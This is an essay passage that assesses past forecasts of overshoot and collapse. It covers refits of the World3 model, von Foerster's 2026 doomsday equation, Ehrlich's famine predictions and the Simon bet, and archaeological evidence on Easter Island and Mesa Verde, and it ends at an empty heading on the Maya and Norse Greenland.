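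Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) were more cautious in *Understanding Global Systems Today*. They fitted the 2004 model to data for 1995 to 2012, starting from BAU2. They found that people had invested more in controlling pollution and raising food productivity than that scenario assumes, and that services had become more productive. They did not assess overshoot, because accurate data on the physical limits do not exist.

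### Refitting 35 numbers

Nebel and three colleagues went further in 2023 by fitting 35 of the model's constants to eight data series covering about fifty years (thirty for services). Their program varied one constant at a time, from half to one and a half times its starting value, and ran the model for each value. It kept the set of constants with the lowest error and repeated the process from there. The error fell quickly for about twenty rounds and then levelled off.

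The comparison used the curves themselves for population, welfare and the footprint, but yearly growth rates for the other five series, because their units did not match. This makes the scores look very different. Food per person has been growing by about 0.5% a year, so a model whose growth rate is wrong by half a percentage point scores about 1, as does a forecast that food per person would never change.

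| Variable (NRMSD, lower is closer) | BAU | BAU2 | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 1.546 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 0.991 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.387 | 0.337 |
| Nonrenewable resources | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 1.010 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.334 | 0.343 |
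| Weighted total | 0.332 | 0.347 | 0.272 |

Refitting the model cut the total error by 18%, from 0.3318 for BAU to 0.2719. Most of the gain came from industry, pollution and services. Food and resources fitted slightly worse than in BAU, and the error for welfare doubled. The refitted model predicted food about as well as the forecast of no change. Food makes up about a third of the weighted total error. Population has the largest weight, but the model matched it so closely that it makes up less than 1% of the total and had almost no influence on the search.

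Many different sets of constants fit about equally well, because the model has many constants and there are only eight data series, each smooth enough to describe with two or three numbers. Nebel and colleagues found this when they started their search for the best fit from different values. When they started from the original stock of ore, the search ended slightly below it. When they started from double that stock, the search ended 30% above the original, with a slightly lower error. The data were therefore not enough to determine the stock of ore, and the timing of the industrial peak depends on that stock.

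Some of the fitted values make no physical sense. The share of working-age people in the labour force came out at 102%. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, which pushed the pollution peak back by about fifty years. Nebel and colleagues concluded that growth ends because of ore shortages rather than pollution, but this depends partly on the longer delay, which they suggested may have come from using carbon dioxide as the proxy for pollution.

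### The lifetime of a factory

Of the World3 constants that Nebel and colleagues refitted, the average lifetime of industrial capital changed most. Their table lists a default of 2.00 years and a fitted value of 15.24 years, an increase of 662%.

The default two-year lifetime for industrial capital is almost certainly wrong. Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap*, which documents this part of World3 and cites the 1974 technical report, gives 14 years. Under the growth formula, reinvestment adds at most 11.7% to industrial capital each year. If factories lasted only two years, half of them would wear out annually and industry would shrink by at least 38% a year, which doesn't match the BAU curve that Nebel and colleagues plotted. Two years is the default lifetime of farm inputs in Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Agr_Inp*, so someone may have copied the wrong entry.

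Measured from 14 years, the change is 9%, which raises industrial growth from 4.6% to 5.2% a year when ore is plentiful. The error may affect only the table, but correcting it removes the most striking evidence that the original constants were far off.

The refitted run behaves much like the standard run, with higher peaks. Industry declines first because of resource depletion, and the linked collapse comes between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues considered the model valid only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise their economies in a collapse, and they said nobody should rely on the timing of the peak. These warnings are hard to reconcile with giving a six-year range for the collapse.

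They looked for signs that the turn had begun. The human welfare index had fallen since 2019 and the education index since 2021, and the death rate had risen in 2020 for the first time since 1964. The pandemic explains all three changes, and the death rate and the welfare index have since recovered.

### Food and factories after the predicted peaks

The best test of World3 is at its turning points, where its scenarios differ from a simple continuation of past trends. Several of the dates the scenarios give for these turning points have now passed.

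Nordhaus reported that in the baseline run of *Beyond the Limits* (1992), food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and then falls by about 4% a year.

| Run | Turning point in the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 baseline | Food per person falls 40% from 1994 | It rose |
| 1992 baseline | Industrial output per person falls from about 2010 | It was still rising in 2025 |
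| Standard run, as read by Turner | Industrial output per person falls from about 2015 | It was still rising in 2025 |
| Standard run, as read by Turner | Death rate rises from about 2020 | It jumped in the pandemic, then fell back |
| Refitted run of Nebel and colleagues | Collapse between 2024 and 2030 | Industry was still growing in mid-2026 |

Food supply per person rose steadily from 1961 to 2013, according to Our World in Data. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) puts it at 2,825 calories a day in 2010 and 3,016 in 2023. Supply was roughly 2,700 in 1994, so a 40% fall since then would have left about 1,600, which is too little for most adults. These figures measure the food available to households, including what they throw away. They are also averages, and hundreds of millions of people still go hungry. But no plausible correction would turn this rise into a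 40% fall.

The 1992 update had made farming more fragile. Nordhaus noted that it cut the average lifetime of farmland from 6,000 years to 1,000 to reflect worse erosion. The later search by Nebel and colleagues lengthened that lifetime by 35% and increased potential farmland by 32%. Food shortages draw capital out of industry in World3, so if food production is higher than expected, industry also grows for longer.

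Industry has kept growing too. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) found that manufacturing grew by nearly 3% in 2024 (cited in EFFRA, *Global Industrial Trends and Europe's Position*, 2026) and by 1.1% in the second quarter of 2025, the fifth quarter of growth in a row (cited in Maluleke, *Global Manufacturing in Q2 2025*, 2025). The UN Statistics Division's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure* gives a yearly rate of 2.7%, apparently for 2025, though it prints the year as 2026. Allowing for population growth, output per person has been rising by nearly 2% a year.

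The oil shock of 2026 had not reversed this by the summer. Gweder and Silungwe (2026), in *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1*, a brief for the International Monetary Fund, found that global industrial production grew 0.5% in the first quarter, with growth in every region. S&P Global's *Global PMI shows sustained manufacturing growth surge, but future optimism fades* (2026), which draws on company surveys, reported that the second quarter was the strongest for manufacturing since 2021. Some of that growth came from firms stockpiling in case supplies failed, and S&P Global (2026) reported that momentum cooled in July for the second month running.

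### Bardi's cliff and Warm's correction

In *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, a post first published in November 2025, Bardi (2026) plotted real industrial output against the refitted curve from Nebel and colleagues and saw a possible steep fall just ahead. He conceded that the 1972 run had put the start of the fall "a little too early", since that date had already passed. But he thought the peak was now close enough to forecast a collapse much as meteorologists forecast the path of a tropical storm, though he added that even hurricanes can change course at the last moment.

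Two months later, a guest post on Bardi's blog, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026), reported that the slump "did not occur". Warm ran the refitted model and got the same graphs as Nebel and colleagues, with industrial output collapsing in 2025 or earlier. He blamed data from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic depressed the economy, and corrected for this by changing one constant. He raised the initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units, which made the industrial curve best fit the world's production of motor vehicles.

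Warm was right to check the forecast against events, and he acknowledged that he could not determine the stock's value. Vehicle production up to 2025 fitted all three values he compared, so choosing between them would depend on data from 2026 to 2028.

His case that 1.55 is realistic is weaker. He treated World3's units as tonnes of coal, oil and gas, although they also cover metals. He found that a Hubbert-style projection of fossil fuels also gives 1,550 billion tonnes, but only when it leaves out China, whereas he fitted the model to vehicle data that include China. Vehicles are also a poor proxy for industry, because their production peaked in 2017 and only returned to that level in 2025, while manufacturing as a whole kept growing.

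Warm still concluded that industrial output is now at its peak. The chromium formula shows why a refit of this kind changes the date so little. If resource use grows by 3.3% a year, increasing the stock from 1.3 to 1.55 delays the same degree of depletion by only ln(1.55/1.3)/0.033, or about five years. Increasing it further to 1.8, Warm's highest realistic figure for fossil fuels, would add about another five. Refitting the stock to each new year of growth will therefore always put the peak a few years away. A few more years of growth would rule out a stock of 1.3 but not a larger one.

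## What became of the dated forecasts

Warm could keep World3's peak a few years in the future by changing one constant. Other forecasters published a date or a number, and most of those dates have passed. The boldest of them expected mass death from crowding or famine, so for them collapse means a fall in population. Others expected only that metals and fuels would become scarce.

### Doomsday on Friday the thirteenth

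In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, wrote in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Verhulst's logistic assumes that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans were an exception. People can communicate, so they can join forces against nature, and a larger population may live better and multiply faster. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population itself:

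dN/dt = aN²

The solution is N = 1/(a(T − t)), which becomes infinite at the date *T*. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but here each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

The three men and women of the Illinois team let the exponent vary and fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They got

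N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7%. The date came out as 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion. The same calculation gives the figures for the other years.

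| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years, world population was above the curve. A 1987 article in *Science*, which Umpleby lists on his website among his own papers, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Demographers had disliked the 1960 article from the start, and the public health expert Harold Dorn made a forecast about it that also failed. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), he predicted in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

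### Why the curve fitted and then failed

The good match in 1994 was a coincidence. The curve's growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. That gives 1.7% in 1970, when the population was actually growing by 2.1%, and 3.0% in 1994, when the actual rate had dropped to about 1.5%. The two lines met in 1994 because the curve's growth was speeding up while the population's was slowing down. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen the mismatch by the mid-1980s, when the curve required 2.4% and the actual rate was about 1.8%.

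The acceleration before 1960 came mostly from falling death rates, so it could not continue forever. There were about 35 births per thousand people in 1960. At that birth rate, the population would have grown by 3.5% a year even if nobody had died. The curve passes 3.5% in 1998, so after that it required women to have more children than they had in 1960, but they had fewer. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes a loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people, and says the loop broke when population growth slowed.

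The data had also never fixed the date as firmly as the margin of 5.5 years suggested. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. Set to match the 1958 population, that version gives about 5.7 billion people in 2020, while the published one gives nearly 27 billion. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, but they measured this in calendar years. Their curve doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and more than three times between 1958 and 2020.

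Commentators disagree about how seriously they meant it. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted on Slashdot, calls the equation a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional times. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replies that von Foerster, whom he knew, wrote the paper tongue in cheek to show that growth could not continue and that people should do something about it. The article supports Rocha. It runs the equation backwards and finds the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It also proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control that would halve the birth rate and bring families down to just over two children. Without such a control, the world birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026).

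### The famines of the 1970s

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They expected mass starvation in poor countries by 1975 and advised the United States to send food only to countries it could still save. They considered India beyond saving. A year later the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was lost. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

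Both books appeared after the failed monsoons of 1965 and 1966, when India depended on American wheat. But Indian farmers had already begun to plant high-yielding varieties, and the wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich had written that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India had added that many people by the early 1980s, and it grew most of the food itself.

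Famines killed roughly three to four million people worldwide in the 1970s. The forecast of "hundreds of millions" of deaths was at least fifty times too high, even if the phrase means only 200 million. The decade's worst famines, in Cambodia and Bangladesh, were caused more by politics, war and lost wages than by any worldwide food shortage.

Ehrlich's forecast looks more accurate if it counts people who died of disease because hunger had weakened them. Meadows and colleagues estimated in 1972 that malnutrition caused, directly or indirectly, 10 to 20 million deaths a year, which would be 100 to 200 million over a decade. However, people were already dying at this rate when Ehrlich wrote, and he was forecasting something new. Malnutrition has since become less common, contrary to what he expected. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits to Constraint* reports the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg's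 figures, which show that the malnourished share of the world's population fell from 35% in 1972 to 16% about forty years later. Because the population nearly doubled, the number of malnourished people fell only from about 1.3 billion to 1.1 billion.

### The bet on five metals

In 1980 Ehrlich accepted a bet from Julian Simon, the economist who thought human ingenuity was the ultimate resource. Simon predicted that chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten would become cheaper over the next ten years, and Ehrlich predicted that they would become more expensive (Perry 2026, *Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?*). Ehrlich and two colleagues chose the metals and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him.

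The world gained about 800 million people in those ten years, and the basket lost more than half its value. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was right that prices would fall over the decade, but he was also lucky. Metal prices were high in 1980 after shortages in previous years, and the international cartel that had held up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time.

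That figure is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it looks, because bets that start a year apart share nine years. The whole century contains only about eleven separate decades, and eleven tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads over a quarter of the time. The data are consistent with prices that drift up and down without a lasting trend.

Nordhaus's prices, which fell by around 2% a year, are consistent with this because he measured them against wages, and American wages rose roughly 2% a year faster than consumer prices. Copper therefore cost about the same as before relative to other goods, but far less in hours of work. Simon would usually have won a bet on prices measured in hours of work, but his chances were about even on the terms he actually offered.

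Neither outcome is strong evidence about how many people the Earth can support, which was what both men cared about. In the mid-1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. He would have won on life expectancy but probably lost on temperature and carbon dioxide.

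### What the 1972 book printed

*The Limits to Growth* has a table that gives three lifetimes, in years from about 1970, for each of 19 minerals and fuels. The second, called the exponential index, is the lifetime if use keeps growing at the current rate.

| Resource | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Mercury | 13 | 13 | 41 |
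| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 |

In 1989 Ronald Bailey wrote in *Forbes* that the book had forecast the end of the world's gold by 1981, its mercury by 1985, its tin by 1987, its oil by 1992 and its copper by 1993. These dates come from adding the book's resource lifetimes under growing use to 1972. Bardi (2011), in *Cassandra’s curse*, traces how the claim spread, even into Stavins's comment on Nordhaus's 1992 paper. Bardi thinks Bailey took the dates from the table's second column, but that column lists tonnages. Lomborg writes that the book predicted that aluminium, copper, gold, oil and other resources would run out before 2013. This too fits only the lifetimes that assume growing use and known reserves. With five times the reserves, gold is the only one of the 19 resources that runs out before 2013. Reason's *The Limits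 of The Limits to Growth* uses the lifetimes at constant use instead.

Meadows and colleagues did not predict any of these dates. They wrote that real availability would depend on much more complicated factors, and followed the table with the chromium simulation. But a hurried reader could easily take some of their wording for a forecast. They called the exponential index "the probable lifetime of each resource" if growth continued, and said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the then-current rate of growth.

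Critics would have a stronger case if they used the table's most generous column, which assumes five times the known reserves. Its dates for gold, mercury, silver, copper, natural gas, oil and zinc have all passed, and all seven are still on sale. One reason is that use grew more slowly than the table assumed. Copper use grew by about 2.3% a year instead of 4.6%, and industry has largely stopped using mercury. Known reserves can also grow, because they include only the ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit. Miners have dug up more than twice the copper that the 1972 table listed, and known copper reserves are now about three times as large as they were then.

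In a 1995 column, Donella Meadows (2012) said that *The Limits to Growth* "makes no absolute predictions" and offered only if-then scenarios. She was right that it never said oil would run out by the 1990s or that modern society would perish by the 1980s. But it did say that growth would certainly stop within a century if nothing major changed, and it gave several figures for 2000.

| Figure for 2000 | Printed in 1972 | Actual |
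|---|---|---|
| World population | About 7 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 380 parts per million | 370 |
| American nuclear capacity | Over 900 gigawatts | About 98 |
| Japanese income per head, relative to American | 2.1 times | About 1.1 times |
| Chinese income per head, relative to Indian | 0.7 times | About 2.2 times |

The two income ratios come from a table that Meadows and colleagues labelled "not predictions". They said it showed only the world's direction, towards a wider absolute gap between rich and poor countries. The gap between the United States and both China and India widened up to 2000, so the direction was right, but most of the numbers were badly wrong.

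The carbon dioxide forecast was the closest, but simply extending the 1970 rate of increase would have been more accurate. The Mauna Loa record in Hawaii shows 325.68 parts per million in 1970 and 369.71 in 2000 (NOAA 2024). Meadows and colleagues noted that the level was rising by about 1.5 a year, which would have brought it to 370.7 by 2000. They assumed the rise would speed up and projected 380, a level the air reached in 2005.

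*The Limits to Growth* also forecast a desperate shortage of land before 2000 if each person continued to need 0.4 hectares and population growth did not slow. But population growth slowed, and by 2000 farmers fed each person from about a quarter of a hectare.

Except for China's income, these errors came from expecting too much growth. *The Limits to Growth* went wrong mainly because it extrapolated the boom of the 1960s. Slower growth would delay reaching the limits.

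### Warnings that defeat themselves

Defenders often say that a warning can turn out wrong because people heeded it and avoided the disaster. The ozone layer is the best example. Chemists warned in 1974 that refrigerants and aerosol gases would destroy it, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and production fell. Meadows herself complained that the world took 15 years to believe the scientists and another 15 to stop making the chemicals. Even so, one can identify the warning, the action and the effect, and they came in that order.

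The famine forecasts fail this test. India imported 18,000 tonnes of high-yielding seed wheat from Mexico in 1966, before either book came out, and the plant breeding behind it had begun in the 1940s. Ehrlich also wrote that no crash programme could prevent the deaths, so if action did prevent them, he was wrong about that too.

The evidence on population is mixed. Fear of overpopulation led governments and foundations to pay for family planning, and some governments went much further. India carried out about eight million sterilisations in 1976–77, many under duress. On a trip to Helsinki in 1978, the Chinese missile engineer Song Jian came across European population models inspired by the Club of Rome's work. His own projections later helped persuade China's government to adopt its one-child policy. But the country's fertility rate had already fallen from about six children per woman in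 1970 to fewer than three by 1979, partly because of earlier birth-control campaigns. Brazil's birth rate fell steeply without a national programme to lower it. Rising incomes, better schooling and access to contraception explain more of the worldwide decline in birth rates than any forecast does.

The defence is weakest on metals, where mine owners and manufacturers responded to prices, as the economists had predicted.

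Without a test of this kind, no warning could ever count as a failure, because the forecaster could claim to have been right if the disaster came and to have prevented it if it didn't. A forecaster who wants credit for prevention should therefore say beforehand what action would be enough, as von Foerster's team did when they specified just over two children per family.

### Keeping a fair score

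The forecasts in this section are well known because they were dramatic and wrong. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the fixed date and the talk of squeezing people to death made the 1960 article memorable. Accurate, undramatic forecasts get less attention. Few people remember that in 1958 the United Nations projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, which was only about 2% too high.

It would be fairer to pick a quantity first and then collect every forecast of it, including the optimistic ones. For example, forecasts of world population in 2000 can be compared with the actual figure of about 6.15 billion.

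| Forecast | Billions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1958 | 6.28 | +2% |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | 6.9 | +12% |
| Meadows and colleagues, 1972 | About 7 | +14% |

The latest forecast had the most data and the shortest period to predict, but it was the least accurate because it came out when growth was near its peak. The ranking also depends on the year in which the forecasts are checked. Von Foerster's curve was almost exactly right in 1994, but by 2020 it was more than three times the actual figure. A forecast should therefore be scored at several dates, on its rate of change as well as its level.

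The nuclear figure in the 1972 book was nine times too high. It came from a 1971 article in *Scientific American* by the engineer Chauncey Starr, an advocate of nuclear power. If critics count the error against *The Limits to Growth*, they should also count it against optimists such as Starr.

Conditional forecasts are harder to judge. When the condition fails, as it did for copper, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, but a forecaster whose conditions always fail has told people little about the future. The Conversation defends the 1972 book because it set out to explore how systems behave, not to predict accurately. That is a fair answer to someone who mocks the book because gold did not run out in 1981, but it also means that nobody can cite the table as a forecast that came true.

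In The Limits to Growth, Meadows and colleagues wrote that most important minerals would be extremely costly in a hundred years, around 2072, whatever miners discovered, as long as demand kept growing exponentially. They did not say how costly, or whether to measure the cost in dollars or hours of work. The rerun of Simon's bet suggests that the choice of measure could decide whether the forecast proves right.

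## Did past societies overshoot?

Forecasts of collapse have done badly so far, but writers in the overshoot tradition also cite past societies. Tainter (2006), in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*, noted that writing on sustainability emphasises the belief that growing populations or mass consumption degraded the resources of earlier societies. The favourite example is Easter Island. According to Resilience's *Energy and ecology*, the islanders overshot their carrying capacity, and as a result the first European visitors in 1722 found about 2,000 survivors living in caves and eating one another.

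The dispute over Easter Island is about whether its population collapsed. In the other cases below, "collapse" can also mean the end of a government or a way of life.

### Diamond's Easter Island

The geographer Jared Diamond made Easter Island famous as a warning in *Easter's End* (1995) and in his book *Collapse* (2005). The island measures 164 square kilometres and lies 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited land. Polynesian voyagers had settled it by about 1250. It was covered in palm forest, which the settlers cleared for farmland, firewood and canoes, and to move their giant stone statues, the moai. In Diamond's account, without trees they could no longer build the canoes they needed to catch deep-sea fish, and rain and wind carried off the bare soil. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Time's *When Things Fall Apart*, that the consequences "start with starvation, a population crash,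 and a descent into cannibalism". In the usual version, the population fell by 80 to 90% in the 1600s, from about 15,000 to the 1,500 to 3,000 that European visitors estimated in the next century.

Much of this is plausible. The islanders left nearly 1,000 statues, and the island had almost no trees by 1722. Oral tradition dates the last statue to 1620, according to PBS's *The Fate of Easter Island*. The palms grew slowly, and people without canoes could not leave, just as the reindeer could not leave St Matthew Island.

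But nobody counted Easter Island's people before 1722. Scholars inferred the figure of 15,000 from the monuments and guesses about farmland, so the crash is the difference between that estimate and a later observation. If the estimate is too high, there may have been no crash.

### Dating the platforms and the settlements

If Easter Island's society broke down around 1600, people should have stopped building the stone platforms, or ahu, on which the statues stood. DiNapoli, Rieth and colleagues (2020), in *A model-based approach to the tempo of "collapse"*, tested this with radiocarbon dates from 11 platforms. Material under a platform must be older than the platform itself, and material from wings and ramps added later must be younger, so they used the order of construction to narrow down the dates. They found that building began soon after settlement, sped up between the early 1300s and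 the mid-1400s, and continued after Europeans arrived in 1722.

This counts against a general breakdown, but platform building does not directly measure population. Statues may also have a different history from platforms. *Megalithic statue (moai) production on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)*, a study of the main quarry, reports that islanders put up the statues between the 13th and 17th centuries.

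The main defence of an early collapse is *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, by Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020). They added up the probability curves of 244 radiocarbon dates from 95 sites, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. The total fell in 1430–1550 and again in 1640–1700, both before any European arrived. They then fitted the logistic equation to this curve. It accounted for 61% of the variation with a fixed carrying capacity, and about 90% when the carrying capacity could change with palm cover or a drought index.

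Lima and colleagues concluded that a long drying of the climate had reduced the island's harvests. They thought people cut down the forest because they needed more farmland, and that deforestation did not itself cause the collapse. They agreed with Diamond that a collapse happened, but attributed it to a different cause.

In *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021), DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues replied that the first decline was probably an artefact of radiocarbon calibration. Archaeologists use a calibration curve to convert radiocarbon ages into calendar years. The curve is steep between about 1375 and 1500, and the conversion method that Lima and colleagues used concentrates probability in those years, which creates a peak followed by an apparent fall. DiNapoli's team simulated the whole process, including its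 errors, for 201 dates and four growth models like Lima's. All four showed steady growth until 1722, and the estimated effects of palm cover and drought were close to zero.

They admitted that their sample was too small to say which of the four models was best. The 201 dates, spread over six centuries, average about 34 a century, and chance alone would move a count that size up or down by about 17%. A lasting fall of 80% would still be clear, but a fall of 20% could easily be missed.

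Other dating evidence supports the same conclusion. The archaeologist Christopher Stevenson had told PBS that the loss of the forest may have hit the farm economy hard. He and his colleagues later analyzed 428 dates from obsidian, a volcanic glass, and rejected an island-wide collapse before European contact. Lima and colleagues interpreted the same dates as evidence that farming slowed in some parts of the island but not in others.

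### How many people the gardens could feed

The people of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) covered fields with broken rock, which kept the soil moist and added minerals. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, measured the area of these rock gardens. They trained software on rock gardens and other ground that archaeologists had surveyed on foot, then applied it to satellite images in short-wave infrared, which is sensitive to moisture and minerals. The software classified about 82% of its test samples correctly, compared with about 60% for an earlier satellite survey. Davis and colleagues found 0.76 square kilometres of rock gardens, while the earlier survey had found at least 4.9.

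By this calculation, the gardens could feed at most 3,901 people on sweet potatoes, and about 2,000 in an average case. Adding half as much again to the average estimate for seafood and other crops gave 3,000, the number that early visitors reported.

The agreement appears to come from an arithmetic error. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but their calculation uses 760. The smaller figure must be right, because they say they found about a fifth of the lowest earlier estimate, and 760 hectares would exceed that estimate. At their best yield of 5.09 tons a hectare, 76 hectares produce 387 tons a year, which feeds about 390 people. The average case, which includes seafood and other crops, feeds about 300.

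Visitors saw far more than 300 people, so either the islanders grew most of their food elsewhere or the survey missed most of the gardens. Critics had suggested both. Stevenson told Science News, in *A new study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an 'ecocide'*, that there are rock gardens halfway up the largest volcano, where the new map shows none. The archaeologists Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg had found signs of crops at an inland statue quarry, where the soil was fertile enough to farm without rocks. The garden survey therefore can't give an upper limit for the population. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, most archaeologists' estimates fall between 4,000 and 9,000.

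### Fifteen genomes

The best test so far uses DNA rather than evidence from farmland or monuments. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the DNA of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris by 1935. They were probably born around 1800, after the supposed crash.

When a population shrinks to a few people, everyone later descends from those few, and certain genetic variants appear together more often than chance would predict. The team used these associations to estimate the island's effective population size, roughly the number of people who passed on their genes, over the previous 100 generations. It was lowest about 28 generations before the 15 were born, and then rose steadily. The team attributes the low point to the small group that settled the island. *Polynesian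 Founder Effects* (2026), a report on a new genetic study of Polynesians, also describes founding bottlenecks more severe than those of the Finns or the Amish.

Moreno-Mayar and colleagues then simulated genomes from islands with and without a second crash. The simulations without one matched best, and those in which only 10 to 50% of the people survived did not fit. A mismatch this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. A second test, based on stretches of DNA that a person inherited in identical form from both parents, was weaker and ruled out only crashes that left a fifth of the population or less.

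The genomes are better evidence for the shape of the population curve than for its height. The simulations that fitted them had growth below 0.3% a year, which would multiply a population by at most about four between 1250 and 1722. Taken literally, this means that a population of 3,000 in 1722 would need more than 700 settlers in 1250, who would have required an implausibly large fleet. The team warned against converting effective population size into a head count.

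Hunt and Lipo, the archaeologists best known for rejecting the collapse, co-authored both of DiNapoli's radiocarbon studies and the garden survey, so the three findings are not independent. The genome study, by a different group using different evidence, rules out a crash as large as the one Diamond described, but a decline of a quarter or a third would still be possible.

### What both sides accept

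Easter Island's forest did disappear. People burned and cut it, and the rats that came with them probably stopped it growing back. DiNapoli's team argues that this did little harm, because cleared land could grow crops and there is no evidence that palms were an important food. Lima and colleagues argue that the island lost soil and fresh water until stone gardens slowed the erosion. However, Diamond's account depends on the islanders having lost fish as a food source, and chemical analysis of their bones suggests that 35 to 45% of their food came from the sea.

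Catastrophe came to Easter Island later, in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders seized a third of the islanders. Smallpox followed, and the population fell to about 110. *What really happened on Easter Island?* (Marshall, 2026) recounts that the surgeon J. Linton Palmer saw toppled statues and an almost empty island when he landed in 1868. Observers could easily mistake the results of the raids for something the islanders had done to themselves.

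The mistake, if it was one, spread to other fields, where DiNapoli and colleagues listed twenty papers that used the island as a model of collapse, including the one by Brander and Taylor. In Brander and Taylor's model, the population ends at 38% of its peak. The genome study excludes a drop of that size, but the crashes it simulated were sudden, while the model's decline takes centuries. Badoual and colleagues still value the model but accept that recent research has disproved the crash, which leaves the model without its best-known example.

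### The Pueblo villages of Mesa Verde

The Four Corners region of the American Southwest offers better evidence, because tree rings date its buildings to the year. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* (Ortman, 2026) describes how maize farmers settled the central Mesa Verde area around 600 and how their population grew from a few thousand to about 26,000 by 1260. By then, many farmed land that produced maize only in wetter decades.

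A drought began in 1275. As many as a third of the people lived on land that could grow no crop in at least five of the next ten years, and their neighbours had little food to spare. What is now Mesa Verde National Park had 15 people per square kilometre, and about 15% of its land had suitable soil, so there was one hectare of suitable land per person. A hectare yielded about 173 kilograms of maize a year, and a person needed about 160. Even the best land could therefore have fed only about 8% more people than already lived on it.

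Famine and violence followed. Attackers killed at least 40 people at Castle Rock Pueblo. Builders cut more than 100 of the surviving dated timbers in every five-year period from 1250 to 1275, then stopped. By 1285 the area was probably empty. Most of its people had survived and walked about 400 kilometres to the northern Rio Grande valley, perhaps 15,000 of them in the 1270s, and in the long run they lived much better there. Some archaeologists dispute the destination.

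This was overshoot in the sense that by 1275 the region held more people than it could support in a dry decade. It had come through earlier dry decades with fewer people. But drought lowered the carrying capacity, and in Ortman's account, unlike Diamond's, the farmers did not lower it by ruining their land.

### The Maya lowlands and Norse Greenland

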